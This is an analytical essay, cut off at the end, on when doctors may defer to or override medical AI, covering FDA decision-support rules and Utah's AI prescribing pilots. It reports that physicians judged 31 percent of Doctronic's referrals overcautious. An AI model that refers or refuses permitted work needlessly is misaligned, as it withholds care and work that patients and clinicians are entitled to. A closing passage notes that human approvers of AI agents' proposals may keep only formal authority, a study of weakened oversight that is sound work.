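The doctor and the model disagree about 220 patients. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right about each of these patients, and the model is right about 160, or 73 percent. Whatever the numbers, whichever is more accurate overall must also be right in most of the disagreements, because cases where both are right or both are wrong add equally to the two scores. If the doctor overrides the model every time they disagree, she is right about 800 patients, the same number as without the model.

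But she can choose when to override. Each override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. If she overrides k times and the model is wrong in a share w of those cases, the number of right answers changes by

kw − k(1 − w) = k(2w − 1),

which is positive only if w is more than one half. Say she overrides only in the 50 cases where she is surest, and the model is wrong in 35 of them. The two together are then right about 900 + 35 − 15 = 920 patients. That is better than the model alone, even though the person correcting it is less accurate than it is. If the model is wrong in only 15 of the 50, the total falls to 880.

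So the argument depends on the claim that she can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong. The overall scores of 90 and 80 percent don't show whether she can. A hospital could find out by recording every override and checking later who was right. Trials of clinicians working with and without AI could test whether real doctors choose their overrides well.

### Unequal costs and missing facts

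Mistakes in medicine are rarely equally bad. In the earlier example of a 10 percent action threshold, treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. Overriding a "no clot" answer means treating the patient, which does more good than harm if the model is wrong in more than 10 percent of such cases. Overriding a "clot" answer means withholding treatment, which is better only if the model is wrong in more than 90 percent of such cases.

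A doctor can therefore make the combined answers less accurate and still help her patients. Suppose she treats 50 patients whom the model had cleared, and 10 of them turn out to have a clot. She has corrected 10 of the model's answers and made 40 correct ones wrong. But if treating a clot does nine units of good and a needless treatment does one unit of harm, she has done 90 units of good and 40 of harm. She still needs some basis for choosing these patients. If the hospital has set the model's cut-off at a 10 percent risk and the model is well calibrated, most patients it clears will not be worth treating, and picking 50 at random would do harm.

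A doctor may have reason to depart from a model's output because she knows something that its data don't include. A model that detects skin cancer from photographs, for example, can't feel a mole. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with an experienced melanographer (a technician who takes images of skin), who listed some of what is missing, including how long the mole has been there, whether it is rough or raised, and whether it itches. Suppose a model gives a mole a 5 percent chance of being a melanoma, and the patient mentions that it has begun to itch. If itching is five times as common with melanomas as with harmless moles that look the same in a photograph, the odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of about 21 percent. If the threshold for a biopsy is 10 percent, the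 doctor should now take one, even if she thinks the model judged the photograph correctly.

Strict pre-emption would require the doctor to disregard the itch. A defender of pre-emption could reply that the model has authority only over what the photograph shows. That seems right, but the doctor has to answer a wider question, and the track-record argument doesn't apply to it.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of counting the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor might raise a sepsis model's risk estimate because the patient feels hot, when his fever is already among the model's inputs. To override a model well, doctors need to know which facts went into it, and this may matter more than knowing how the model combined them.

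### Weighing instead of replacing

Lange thinks that full pre-emption is a mistake with human experts and a worse one with AI. Any expert can overlook something a layperson knows, but an AI system's impressive record may lead people to assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their competence, while AI systems, he argues, lack such signs of failure. A patient who gives up her own reasons for a doctor's can often reconstruct the doctor's thinking, but a doctor who gives up hers for an opaque model's output gets no reasons to replace them.

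Lange overstates the lack of warning signs, since engineers can build a system that outputs "I don't know" instead of an answer, as they did with the infection detector. His point about overlooked facts is stronger because it holds no matter how accurate the model is.

He proposes a total evidence view, on which an output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. A user should withhold or revisit deference to the system on any of four grounds:

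- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers, which brings Lange close to the view he rejects. For example, a radiologist might think a scan is normal when a more accurate model classifies it as abnormal. She has no extra facts, the model is within its domain and has no known bias, and nobody as reliable as the model has looked at the scan. Under Lange's rule she defers, and her own reading counts for nothing. If her reading were really one piece of evidence among others, it should lower her confidence in the output at least a little.

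Even then, it would rarely change what she does. Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of disease is 78 percent, hers is 40 percent, and she gives the model's figure three times the weight of her own. Her combined estimate is 68.5 percent. She would act differently from someone who adopted the model's figure only if the action threshold lay between 68.5 and 78 percent. The thresholds of 10 and 20 percent in the earlier examples are far below both.

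In other cases the two views lead to different actions. When a mole itches, Lange's rule lets the doctor reconsider whether to defer to the model, which strict pre-emption rules out. If she is about as reliable as the model, her disagreement seems to be enough to suspend deference. The biggest practical difference may be that Lange's rule requires her to look at the patient before deferring, because otherwise she can't know whether any of the grounds for suspending deference applies. This takes time, and Lange admits that his account is demanding and that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities under it.

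Rejecting pre-emption leaves open what people owe to those who know better. In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks whether we can still have a duty to believe experts, given that some of them may abuse their position.

### Can a model be an authority at all?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. As Lange presents it, the case depends on how a system functions for its users rather than on whether it has beliefs or intentions. An authority may only need to be much better placed than its users to supply reliable information on some question. A well-tested diagnostic model could then qualify, since its relation to its users is roughly that of an expert to a layperson. Current systems would probably not qualify if an authority had to have beliefs and intend to communicate them. Lange adds that some systems already seem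 to serve as authorities, which he takes as a reason to reject definitions that require beliefs.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, argues that revising our concepts to suit AI, as Hauswald and others do, does little to answer the important questions about it. The complaint is reasonable, because a doctor who learns that a model counts as an authority still doesn't know when to believe it. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are.

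Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue against giving AI authority in medicine. They start from Popowicz's argument that doctors have authority because, unlike most patients, they have the skills and evidence to take part in medical practice, which has its own methods for answering questions. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medical AI relies on a different scientific method. It finds accurate correlations, whereas medicine also looks for causes and tests them against experience. They conclude that AI should be one of medicine's tools and remain under its authority until medicine finds a way to incorporate this difference.

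The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk supports this argument well, because its correlation was accurate but dangerous to act on. But many medical questions are about what condition a patient has, not what effect an action would have. A pathologist deciding whether a slide shows cancer needs a reliable sign, and a correlation can be one. The argument is therefore strong for questions about what will help a patient, but much weaker for questions of diagnosis. On a narrow diagnostic question, a model can be an epistemic authority in the modest sense that doctors have good reason to believe its output.

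### Explanation or validation

A doctor may have good reason to believe a model's output without knowing why the model produced it. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) compares two views about whether this matters. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a model's output if the model has passed safety and reliability tests like those required for drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the model produced that particular output.

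Supporters of validation point out that doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing how they work, because randomised trials showed that they were effective. They also doubt the available explanations of AI outputs. A heat map, for example, colours the areas of a lung image that most influenced the output, but it doesn't show which features of those areas mattered. The doctor is likely to assume they were the ones she had noticed herself. Some critics add that software which explains an output afterwards only produces a plausible story, which may have little to do with how the model reached that output. Holm replies that the ideal gas law also simplifies, and still helps people understand how gases behave. He accepts that explanations of AI outputs don't yet meet that standard.

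Holm's own argument for explanation comes from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient consider the evidence together and the patient's values help settle the choice. In an example he borrows from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first, and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this operation above less drastic treatments. Holm thinks this isn't enough for an informed choice. He demands explanation only for shared decisions and allows that validation may be enough elsewhere.

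The limit is sensible, because a nurse doesn't need an explanation before phoning a doctor about a sepsis alert. It is less clear that the woman needs an explanation of the output. She probably wants to know how long women like her live after each treatment, how certain those figures are, and whether the system used her family history. She could learn all this from good trials and a list of the model's inputs, even if the model stayed opaque, but not from a heat map. So Holm is right that accuracy alone isn't enough for her decision, but she mostly needs more evidence about her options.

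Respect may be a further reason to explain a decision. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* summarises Chan's argument that doctors who can't explain a decision to a patient may fail to treat that patient respectfully, even if the output behind it was reliable.

### When the doctor and the model disagree

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) considers using AI to provide second opinions. When two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to run more tests. Kempt and Nagel call them peers, whose opinions deserve equal weight. A model isn't a peer, because it can't give its reasons or respond to the doctor's. This leaves the doctor with an output she can't argue with or responsibly ignore.

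Under one proposed rule of disagreement, a doctor must ask another doctor for a second opinion if the model's diagnosis contradicts hers. If the diagnoses match, she needs to do nothing more. The rule's proponents compare the model to a colleague who gives a dissenting opinion and dies before he can explain it. However good the colleague's record was, they say, the doctor shouldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

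In the invented group of 1,000 patients, the rule requires 220 second opinions. To do better than following the model, the second doctors would have to be right about more than 160 of those patients. They might not be, because the first doctor was wrong about 160 of them, and colleagues with the same training may well make the same mistakes. The first doctor and the model are both wrong about another 40 patients, and under the rule nobody looks at them again.

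Kempt and Nagel want every diagnosis to have a person who can explain it and take responsibility for it, so they might reply that accuracy isn't their main concern. Among the rule's drawbacks, they note that it saves less time than letting the model diagnose first, and that doctors may be tempted to consult the model before thinking for themselves. They accept that where there are no doctors, the need for some medical care outweighs their worries about responsibility.

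*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests the rule on an imaginary case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut has a small clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, which can cause bleeding, but the treating doctor would rather give no drugs and watch the patient closely. Getting a second opinion could delay treatment that has to start promptly, and the second doctor might recommend something different from both. Pozzi and colleagues also object that the rule treats agreement as safe. A doctor can become surer of a wrong diagnosis because the software's output matches it, which they call "false confirmation".

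They don't think that doctors should always defer or always overrule, either. To warn against overruling, they cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people suffered serious injuries after a staff member overrode a computerised safety system. They advise finding out what the disagreement is about. Dr. Parker accepts that there is a clot, but she can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about a bad experience with anticoagulants. The system doesn't have this information. She might settle on a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the system had proposed at first.

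This is better advice than a rule that treats all disagreements alike. A second reading of the scan would be useless here, because nobody disputes the scan. But Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure should cover every kind of disagreement, and this gives little guidance to a doctor with ten patients at three in the morning. A compromise isn't automatically safe either, since a short course could cause some bleeding and still give too little protection. Hospitals could set different defaults for different kinds of disagreement. If the doctor and the model disagree about what a scan shows, she could ask for another reading, and if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, she could ask the patient.

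### How clinicians describe their own authority

*AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) reports interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about a planned AI tool for assessing risk during labour, partly from the baby's heartbeat. The clinicians welcomed the prospect of more accurate risk estimates, but they regarded themselves as the authorities and wanted to examine the evidence for the tool themselves. They also expected to remain responsible. One obstetrician said you couldn't go to court and say, "Oh the computer told me it's okay." None of them had used the tool, so the interviews can't show how they would behave with it.

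Of the 30 skin cancer clinicians whom Partridge and colleagues interviewed, 25 had used or tested AI imaging tools. Experienced clinicians typically relied on their own judgment and often used AI to check a decision they had already made. In a few cases where they couldn't decide, they treated it as a real second opinion. The clinicians thought beginners might use AI as an expert guide but would be the least likely to notice its errors. Most of the scholars covered by the systematic review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* likewise expect physicians to keep their epistemic authority and their responsibility.

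A doctor who uses a model only for reassurance keeps her authority, but her diagnoses become no more accurate. If the doctor in the invented example consulted the model after every diagnosis and never changed her mind, she would still be right about only 800 patients.

### From believing to acting

Suppose a doctor has settled all these questions and has excellent reason to believe that her patient has a clot. She still can't infer that she may inject him with an anticoagulant. She can be right about the clot without knowing what matters to the patient, which, as Holm notes, may include his religious beliefs.

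Raz's theory doesn't show that greater accuracy gives a right to be followed either. On his normal justification thesis, an authority over someone must help that person comply with the reasons that apply to him. If following a model makes a doctor better at diagnosis, that may be a reason for the doctor to follow it, but the patient gets the injection. To have authority over the patient, the doctor or the model would have to help him comply with his own reasons, including how he weighs a clot against a bleed. Even then, Raz's later condition may rule out that authority, because it excludes matters that are better for a person to decide himself, and what happens to his own body is one of the clearest candidates.

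McMyler points out that a driver who follows satellite navigation doesn't obey it. She may rely on it completely, but she can't hand over any of her responsibility to it, since it isn't an agent. It also can't give her permission, so if the route includes a private road, she still needs the owner's consent. Similarly, a doctor who relies on a model needs permission from another source, such as the patient or the law.

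Being right doesn't give human experts that permission either. McMyler imagines copying the techniques of a neighbour who is a better gardener. You might have every reason to believe this neighbour about when to prune your roses, but she would still be trespassing if she climbed over the fence and pruned them without asking.

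## Who is permitted to intervene: consent, licence and delegation

When an emergency doctor orders antibiotics for a woman with sepsis, she relies on several permissions. The patient has agreed to treatment, the state has licensed the doctor, and the hospital has put her in charge of the case. The nurse who sets up the drip acts on the doctor's order.

| Source of permission | Who gives it | What it covers | Who can withdraw it |
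|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The patient, or someone entitled to speak for them | This treatment, for this patient | The patient, at any time |
| Licence | The state | A whole class of acts, such as prescribing | The state, usually after a disciplinary process |
| Protocol | The hospital | Certain acts by certain staff in stated conditions | The hospital |
| Delegation | Someone who already holds the power | The part of it they pass on | The person who passed it on |

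One permission can't replace another. A patient's consent doesn't make an unlicensed surgeon's operation legal, and a licensed surgeon who operates on a competent adult against his will commits a battery, however much the operation helps. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without waiting for consent, but the other requirements mostly still apply.

When staff follow a protocol based on a model's output, their permission comes from the people who approved the protocol, though it can appear to come from the model. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to take a blood sample whenever a sepsis score passes the cut-off. A nurse can then act on the score without asking a doctor. If the people who approved the protocol withdrew it, she could no longer take a sample on the basis of the score alone.

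### What delegation requires

People can delegate only the powers they hold. A surgeon can't authorise a trainee to ignore a patient's refusal, because the surgeon may not ignore it either. The law also stops people from delegating some powers they do hold. A doctor can usually ask an unlicensed assistant to measure a patient's blood pressure, but not to decide on a prescription.

The delegation also needs a defined scope, or nobody can tell when the delegate has gone beyond it. The delegator must be able to revoke the delegation. Revoking it only helps future patients, so how quickly the delegator learns of a problem matters as much as the formal right to revoke.

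Delegating a task to software differs from delegating it to a nurse, who can refuse it or say that it is beyond her, and who risks her own licence. Software does whatever its configuration allows, so people have to set in advance the limits that a good nurse would partly set herself.

According to the philosopher Philip Nickel, clinicians who trust a tool give it discretionary authority. He borrows the idea of discretion from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Someone has discretion over a question when no principle set in advance settles the answer, even if everyone knows which factors count. Suppose a doctor used to decide whether a frail patient should have an intervention from the chart and her own observations. Her hospital then introduces a colour-coded risk score, and she now decides largely by the colour. On Nickel's account, she has handed some of her discretion to the tool. She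 predicts that it will work well and also thinks it *ought* to, because that is its purpose.

This second expectation places obligations on the people who design and deploy the tool, not on the tool itself. They invited the doctor's trust, so they owe it to her to make sure that the tool does its job. Some philosophers object that nobody can really trust software, because it has no goodwill and can't take responsibility. They add that talk of trusting it draws attention away from the people who can. Nickel replies that the doctor may be trusting those people through the tool, much as someone can trust whoever delivers the parcels to their building without ever meeting them.

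He suggests asking four things about any such tool. What question does the clinician give it discretion over? Are there good reasons for this, such as accuracy or a practical benefit like consistent decisions across a ward? Does the clinician know those reasons? Is the tool's authority confined to that question? A tool fails the third test if, for example, doctors adopt it for their patients' sake but managers secretly use it to compare those doctors.

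Nickel's account explains well what developers owe to clinicians, but a clinician can delegate only decisions that are hers to make, and how much the risk of a bleed matters to a patient is for the patient to decide. Often the clinician hasn't delegated anything. The doctors at Stanford, for example, didn't individually decide that a deterioration score of 65 should prompt a conversation about their patients. When a hospital makes that choice for them, it should answer Nickel's four questions itself.

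### Supporting a decision or making one

In the United States, federal law distinguishes software that supports a clinician's decision from software that needs closer regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria that such software must meet:

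1. Its developer doesn't intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
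4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

Software with a medical purpose that fails any one of these criteria is a device, and its maker generally has to meet the FDA's requirements. The first two criteria concern the input data. The other two concern the software's relation to the clinician and roughly match the difference between a recommendation and a decision.

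The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one recommendation to escape oversight, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). If a patient had only one sensible treatment, the developer would have had to add worse options to the list. The FDA now intends not to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It still holds that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion, and has only said, in nonbinding guidance, that it doesn't intend to act on that failure. Cooley therefore overstates the change when it describes single-recommendation software as able to count as a non-device.

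The FDA's examples show which decision-support software it now intends to oversee. The FDA won't step in if software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee. The FDA also won't step in if software predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, unless it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

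The 24-hour example reflects the FDA's concern with urgency. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, explain that time pressure no longer counts under the third criterion but still counts under the fourth, alongside automation bias. A clinician who has to act at once has little time to consider anything except the output, so being able to review its basis helps her less. Their examples of devices include software that detects sepsis from patient information and alerts a clinician, as the systems at Duke and San Diego do.

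Cooley objects that physicians routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA cites only one article to support its concern about automation bias, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. One old article is weak support for a rule that affects so many products. But the FDA was right to move urgency to the fourth criterion, because a written explanation doesn't make review possible when there is no time for it.

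The fourth criterion has a different weakness. It depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, but clinicians may use it differently. Software doesn't become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation within two seconds. The criteria also help determine only what a company must do before it sells the software, and a doctor who uses it still needs her licence and the patient's consent.

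### A machine that gives the result itself

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic damage to the blood vessels of the retina and gives a result without a clinician having to read the images. People may not notice this damage until they have lost some of their sight. A member of staff in an ordinary primary care office photographs the patient's eyes, and if the pictures are good enough, the software returns one of two results: the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or she doesn't and should be screened again in 12 months.

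The developers had tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre, which graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Their targets, set in advance, were to detect more than 85 percent of the people with the eye disease and clear more than 82.5 percent of those without it. The system detected about 87 percent and cleared about 90 percent.

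The permission covered only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and it allowed the software to refer them but not treat them. A negative result still matters, because the patient may not return for a year. At 87 percent sensitivity, about 13 of every 100 people with the disease would wrongly get a negative result. The FDA knew roughly how often this would happen before it gave permission, and could weigh it against the number of people who would otherwise have had no eye examination.

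### Utah's permission to prescribe

Utah instead permits AI to perform an act reserved for licensed people by setting the law aside for particular companies. Utah Code defines a "regulatory mitigation agreement" as one that permits a participant to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates these agreements. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the regulator concerned, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. Neither can use an agreement to rewrite the underlying rule.

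The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, for renewing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its being titled a draft, permits the company to use its AI to authorise a renewal to a pharmacist. The Division agreed not to treat this as unlawful practice. It also agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who acts only as the named prescriber and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider.

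This last concession is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for the professionals named in its agreements are "untouched". The standards remain in law and patients keep their right to sue, but the Division has promised not to enforce the standards when a clinician allows her name to be used on a prescription she didn't write.

It also makes the source of the permission unclear. The office says that a physician approves every refill, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. That would mean physicians were delegating part of their own power. But the agreement gives the permission to the company, and if physicians could have delegated this power by themselves, Doctronic wouldn't have needed the state. Doctronic's permission is more like the FDA's concession on single recommendations. In both cases, the rule stays in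 place but the regulator has agreed not to enforce it.

The main argument for the pilot is access to care. According to Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, all but five of Utah's counties have at least a partial shortage of primary care physicians. To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a national prescription network for more recent prescriptions, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and new illnesses, and applies clinical guidelines. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. It can renew a broad range of drugs, from vitamin D to anticoagulants such as apixaban, but not controlled substances.

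The software must refer a case to a human physician when the case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician. Patients receive notice of the programme, must consent to it, and can ask for a human physician at any point. Their consent therefore covers the software's role as well as the drug, whereas most hospital patients are not asked to consent to the use of risk scores in their care.

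Doctronic's scope was to stay the same while human review shrank in three phases. Physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before they went to a pharmacy, check renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The agreement lists how well Doctronic matches physicians as one of the measures, but gives no figure that Doctronic must reach.

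Later agreements limit when the software may act without a clinician. Legion Health's service renews some psychiatric medicines, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports its pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* lists the service's hard stops, the conditions under which the software must pass the patient to a clinician. These include pregnancy and signs of suicidality or mania. Nolla Health's acne service may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it also has hard stops, including for patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected.

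| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild acne and start treatment |
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two independent physicians |
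| Test for leaving that stage | No figure in the original agreement; the office must approve | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases, with a 99% test | Weekly |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% a month | Sampling, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month, and every reported harm or disagreement |

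*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the figure of 190 drugs. The office has since removed two, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

In July 2026 physicians were still checking every Doctronic refill before it went out, though the company expected to end these checks soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. Nolla's service opened that month under its first-stage rules. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added two other pilots at the same time, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

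The state office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the autonomous part of its service and restores full human review. Doctronic must report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but its agreement sets no 24-hour deadline. Both reporting rules depend on someone noticing the harm, and a patient who feels dizzy on an old prescription may never connect the dizziness with a renewal that no doctor examined.

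### What agreement with physicians proves

These pilots gain more freedom mainly when their software's decisions match physicians'. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9 percent. They thought 69 percent of the referrals were appropriate and 31 percent were overcautious.

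Counting an overcautious referral as a request that the physician would have renewed, 1,000 requests would divide roughly like this:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would want more first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software refers to a physician | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

A program that approved every request would match the physicians in 742 cases, or 74 percent. The software's 91 percent agreement is therefore a real improvement on no judgment at all, but a smaller one than it sounds. More important, the software would have approved about a quarter (65) of the 258 requests that physicians wouldn't have renewed straight away. In the first phase, a physician catches these before they reach the pharmacy. If physicians later sampled 10 percent of renewals, they would see six or seven of the 65, by which time the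 patients might have taken the drug.

Most of these patients would probably have been fine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, rates the risk from the disagreements up to then as between none and minor-to-moderate. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, so demanding 100 percent agreement would be unfair.

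But software can match doctors' decisions and still be wrong. Doctronic notes in its own proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If they do so too readily, software that makes the same mistake will score well on agreement with them.

The physicians also judged each request from the information that the software had gathered. At a meeting in May, Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, warned that patients may leave out part of their medical history, on purpose or not (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). A physician who reads the software's notes will miss the same omission and agree with the software. To detect this kind of error, someone would have to interview a sample of patients separately or follow what happens to them. The retinal trial used a similar check when it compared the software with specialists who had better pictures.

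Nolla's rule on hard stops is a better test of safety than overall agreement because it singles out the most dangerous errors. How strong the evidence is depends on how many patients in the review should have triggered a stop. If the software misses a proportion m of such patients, the chance that it misses none of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. Software that misses one in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of a perfect score with 20 such patients, but almost no chance with 100. A few hundred acne patients may include few who are pregnant or severely affected, so the state should count them before relying on a finding of no missed stops.

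The right pass mark also depends on the harm at stake. Disagreements about acne cream rarely matter much, so 95 percent agreement may be enough, but a stricter standard makes sense for psychiatric drugs. Doctronic's list includes both supplements and anticoagulants, and a single rate for all of them could be high even if the results for anticoagulants were poor. Utah partly fixed this by changing Doctronic's agreement to require 250 completed prescriptions for each drug group.

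### Who was entitled to decide

In its letter of April 2026, which also addressed procedure, the Utah Medical Licensing Board argued that every refill requires clinical decision-making, because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and check that the drug still works. In its proposal, Doctronic describes refills as repetitive administrative work but also promises a medical history that mirrors a physician's clinical decision-making.

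In Hart's sense of the word, the software exercises no discretion if guidelines settle whether to renew a prescription, and it resembles a nurse who follows a standing order. If guidelines don't settle it, the software exercises judgment that the law reserves for licensed people. Many renewals are probably routine, but the software decides which ones, and the 65 cases in the table are those that physicians thought it had classified wrongly. So the board was right that the task involves judgment, even if most requests need little of it.

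The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Division and the AI office reminded the board that it serves "in an advisory capacity". Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the message to the board had been "no, you don't have a say in it." The two heads also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed that objection in May, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter.

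The state seems to have been legally right, because the legislature had given the office its power and the Division that enforces the licensing rules had signed. The board may well know more about prescribing than anyone who signed, but, as with McMyler's gardener, knowing more doesn't give it a right to decide.

The complaint still needs an answer. On Raz's account, an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment, and an AI policy office can hardly meet that standard on prescribing without medical advice. ABC News reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the refill programme. The state answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. Since then the board has set up a working group that discusses proposals before the state approves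 them. The state already had the legal power, but the working group gives doctors and patients a better reason to accept how the state uses it.

Utah's permission may not have been enough. Doctronic's software looks like a device by the FDA's criteria, because it deals with patients instead of supporting a professional. Also, once physicians stop checking renewals in advance, no professional reviews the basis for a renewal before it takes effect. The company's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. In January, the FDA said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which cites Politico. Lowell Schiller, the agency's former chief counsel, thought it might leave the question to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or eventually make such companies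 comply with its rules. Utah's agreements set aside only state rules, so they can't protect a company if the FDA enforces its own.

Some people would replace these temporary arrangements with a licence for the software. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and that AI should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Licensing is one of four long-term models that Utah officials presented to the board. The licensing model would combine training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement by the Division. The other three are AI that works under a physician's supervision, permission based on clinical trials, and oversight of a system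 throughout its life.

A doctor's licence certifies her competence, lets her do a wide range of things, and gives her something to lose. Tests and a supervised trial period could establish software's competence, perhaps better than they establish a doctor's, since examiners can run a program on thousands of cases. The licence's broad scope is a poor model for software, because competence at renewing blood pressure tablets is no evidence of competence at diagnosing chest pain. Doctors also have limits, but they can usually recognise an unfamiliar case and send the patient elsewhere. The threat of losing a licence would deter only the company behind the software, which has revenue and a reputation at stake.

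Software can also change more abruptly than a doctor can, since a company can replace the model behind a prescribing service over a weekend. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after a state has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. A licence for software would have to name the version that passed the test and specify which changes require a new test.

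## When a human decision-maker really decides

Formal authority is the right to decide a case, which a law, a licence or a hospital protocol can grant. Effective authority is the power to make the outcome depend on one's own judgment. The same person usually has both, but a physician who approves 200 prescription renewals in a morning may have only formal authority.

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described how a manager can have the right to decide while her subordinate has what they called real authority. Suppose she must choose between projects that he has studied and she hasn't. If she broadly trusts his aims, she does best to approve whatever he proposes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, expect the same to happen when people approve the proposals of AI agents. They are writing about AI companies that let agents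 do more and more of their research, but the point applies equally to a hospital ward.

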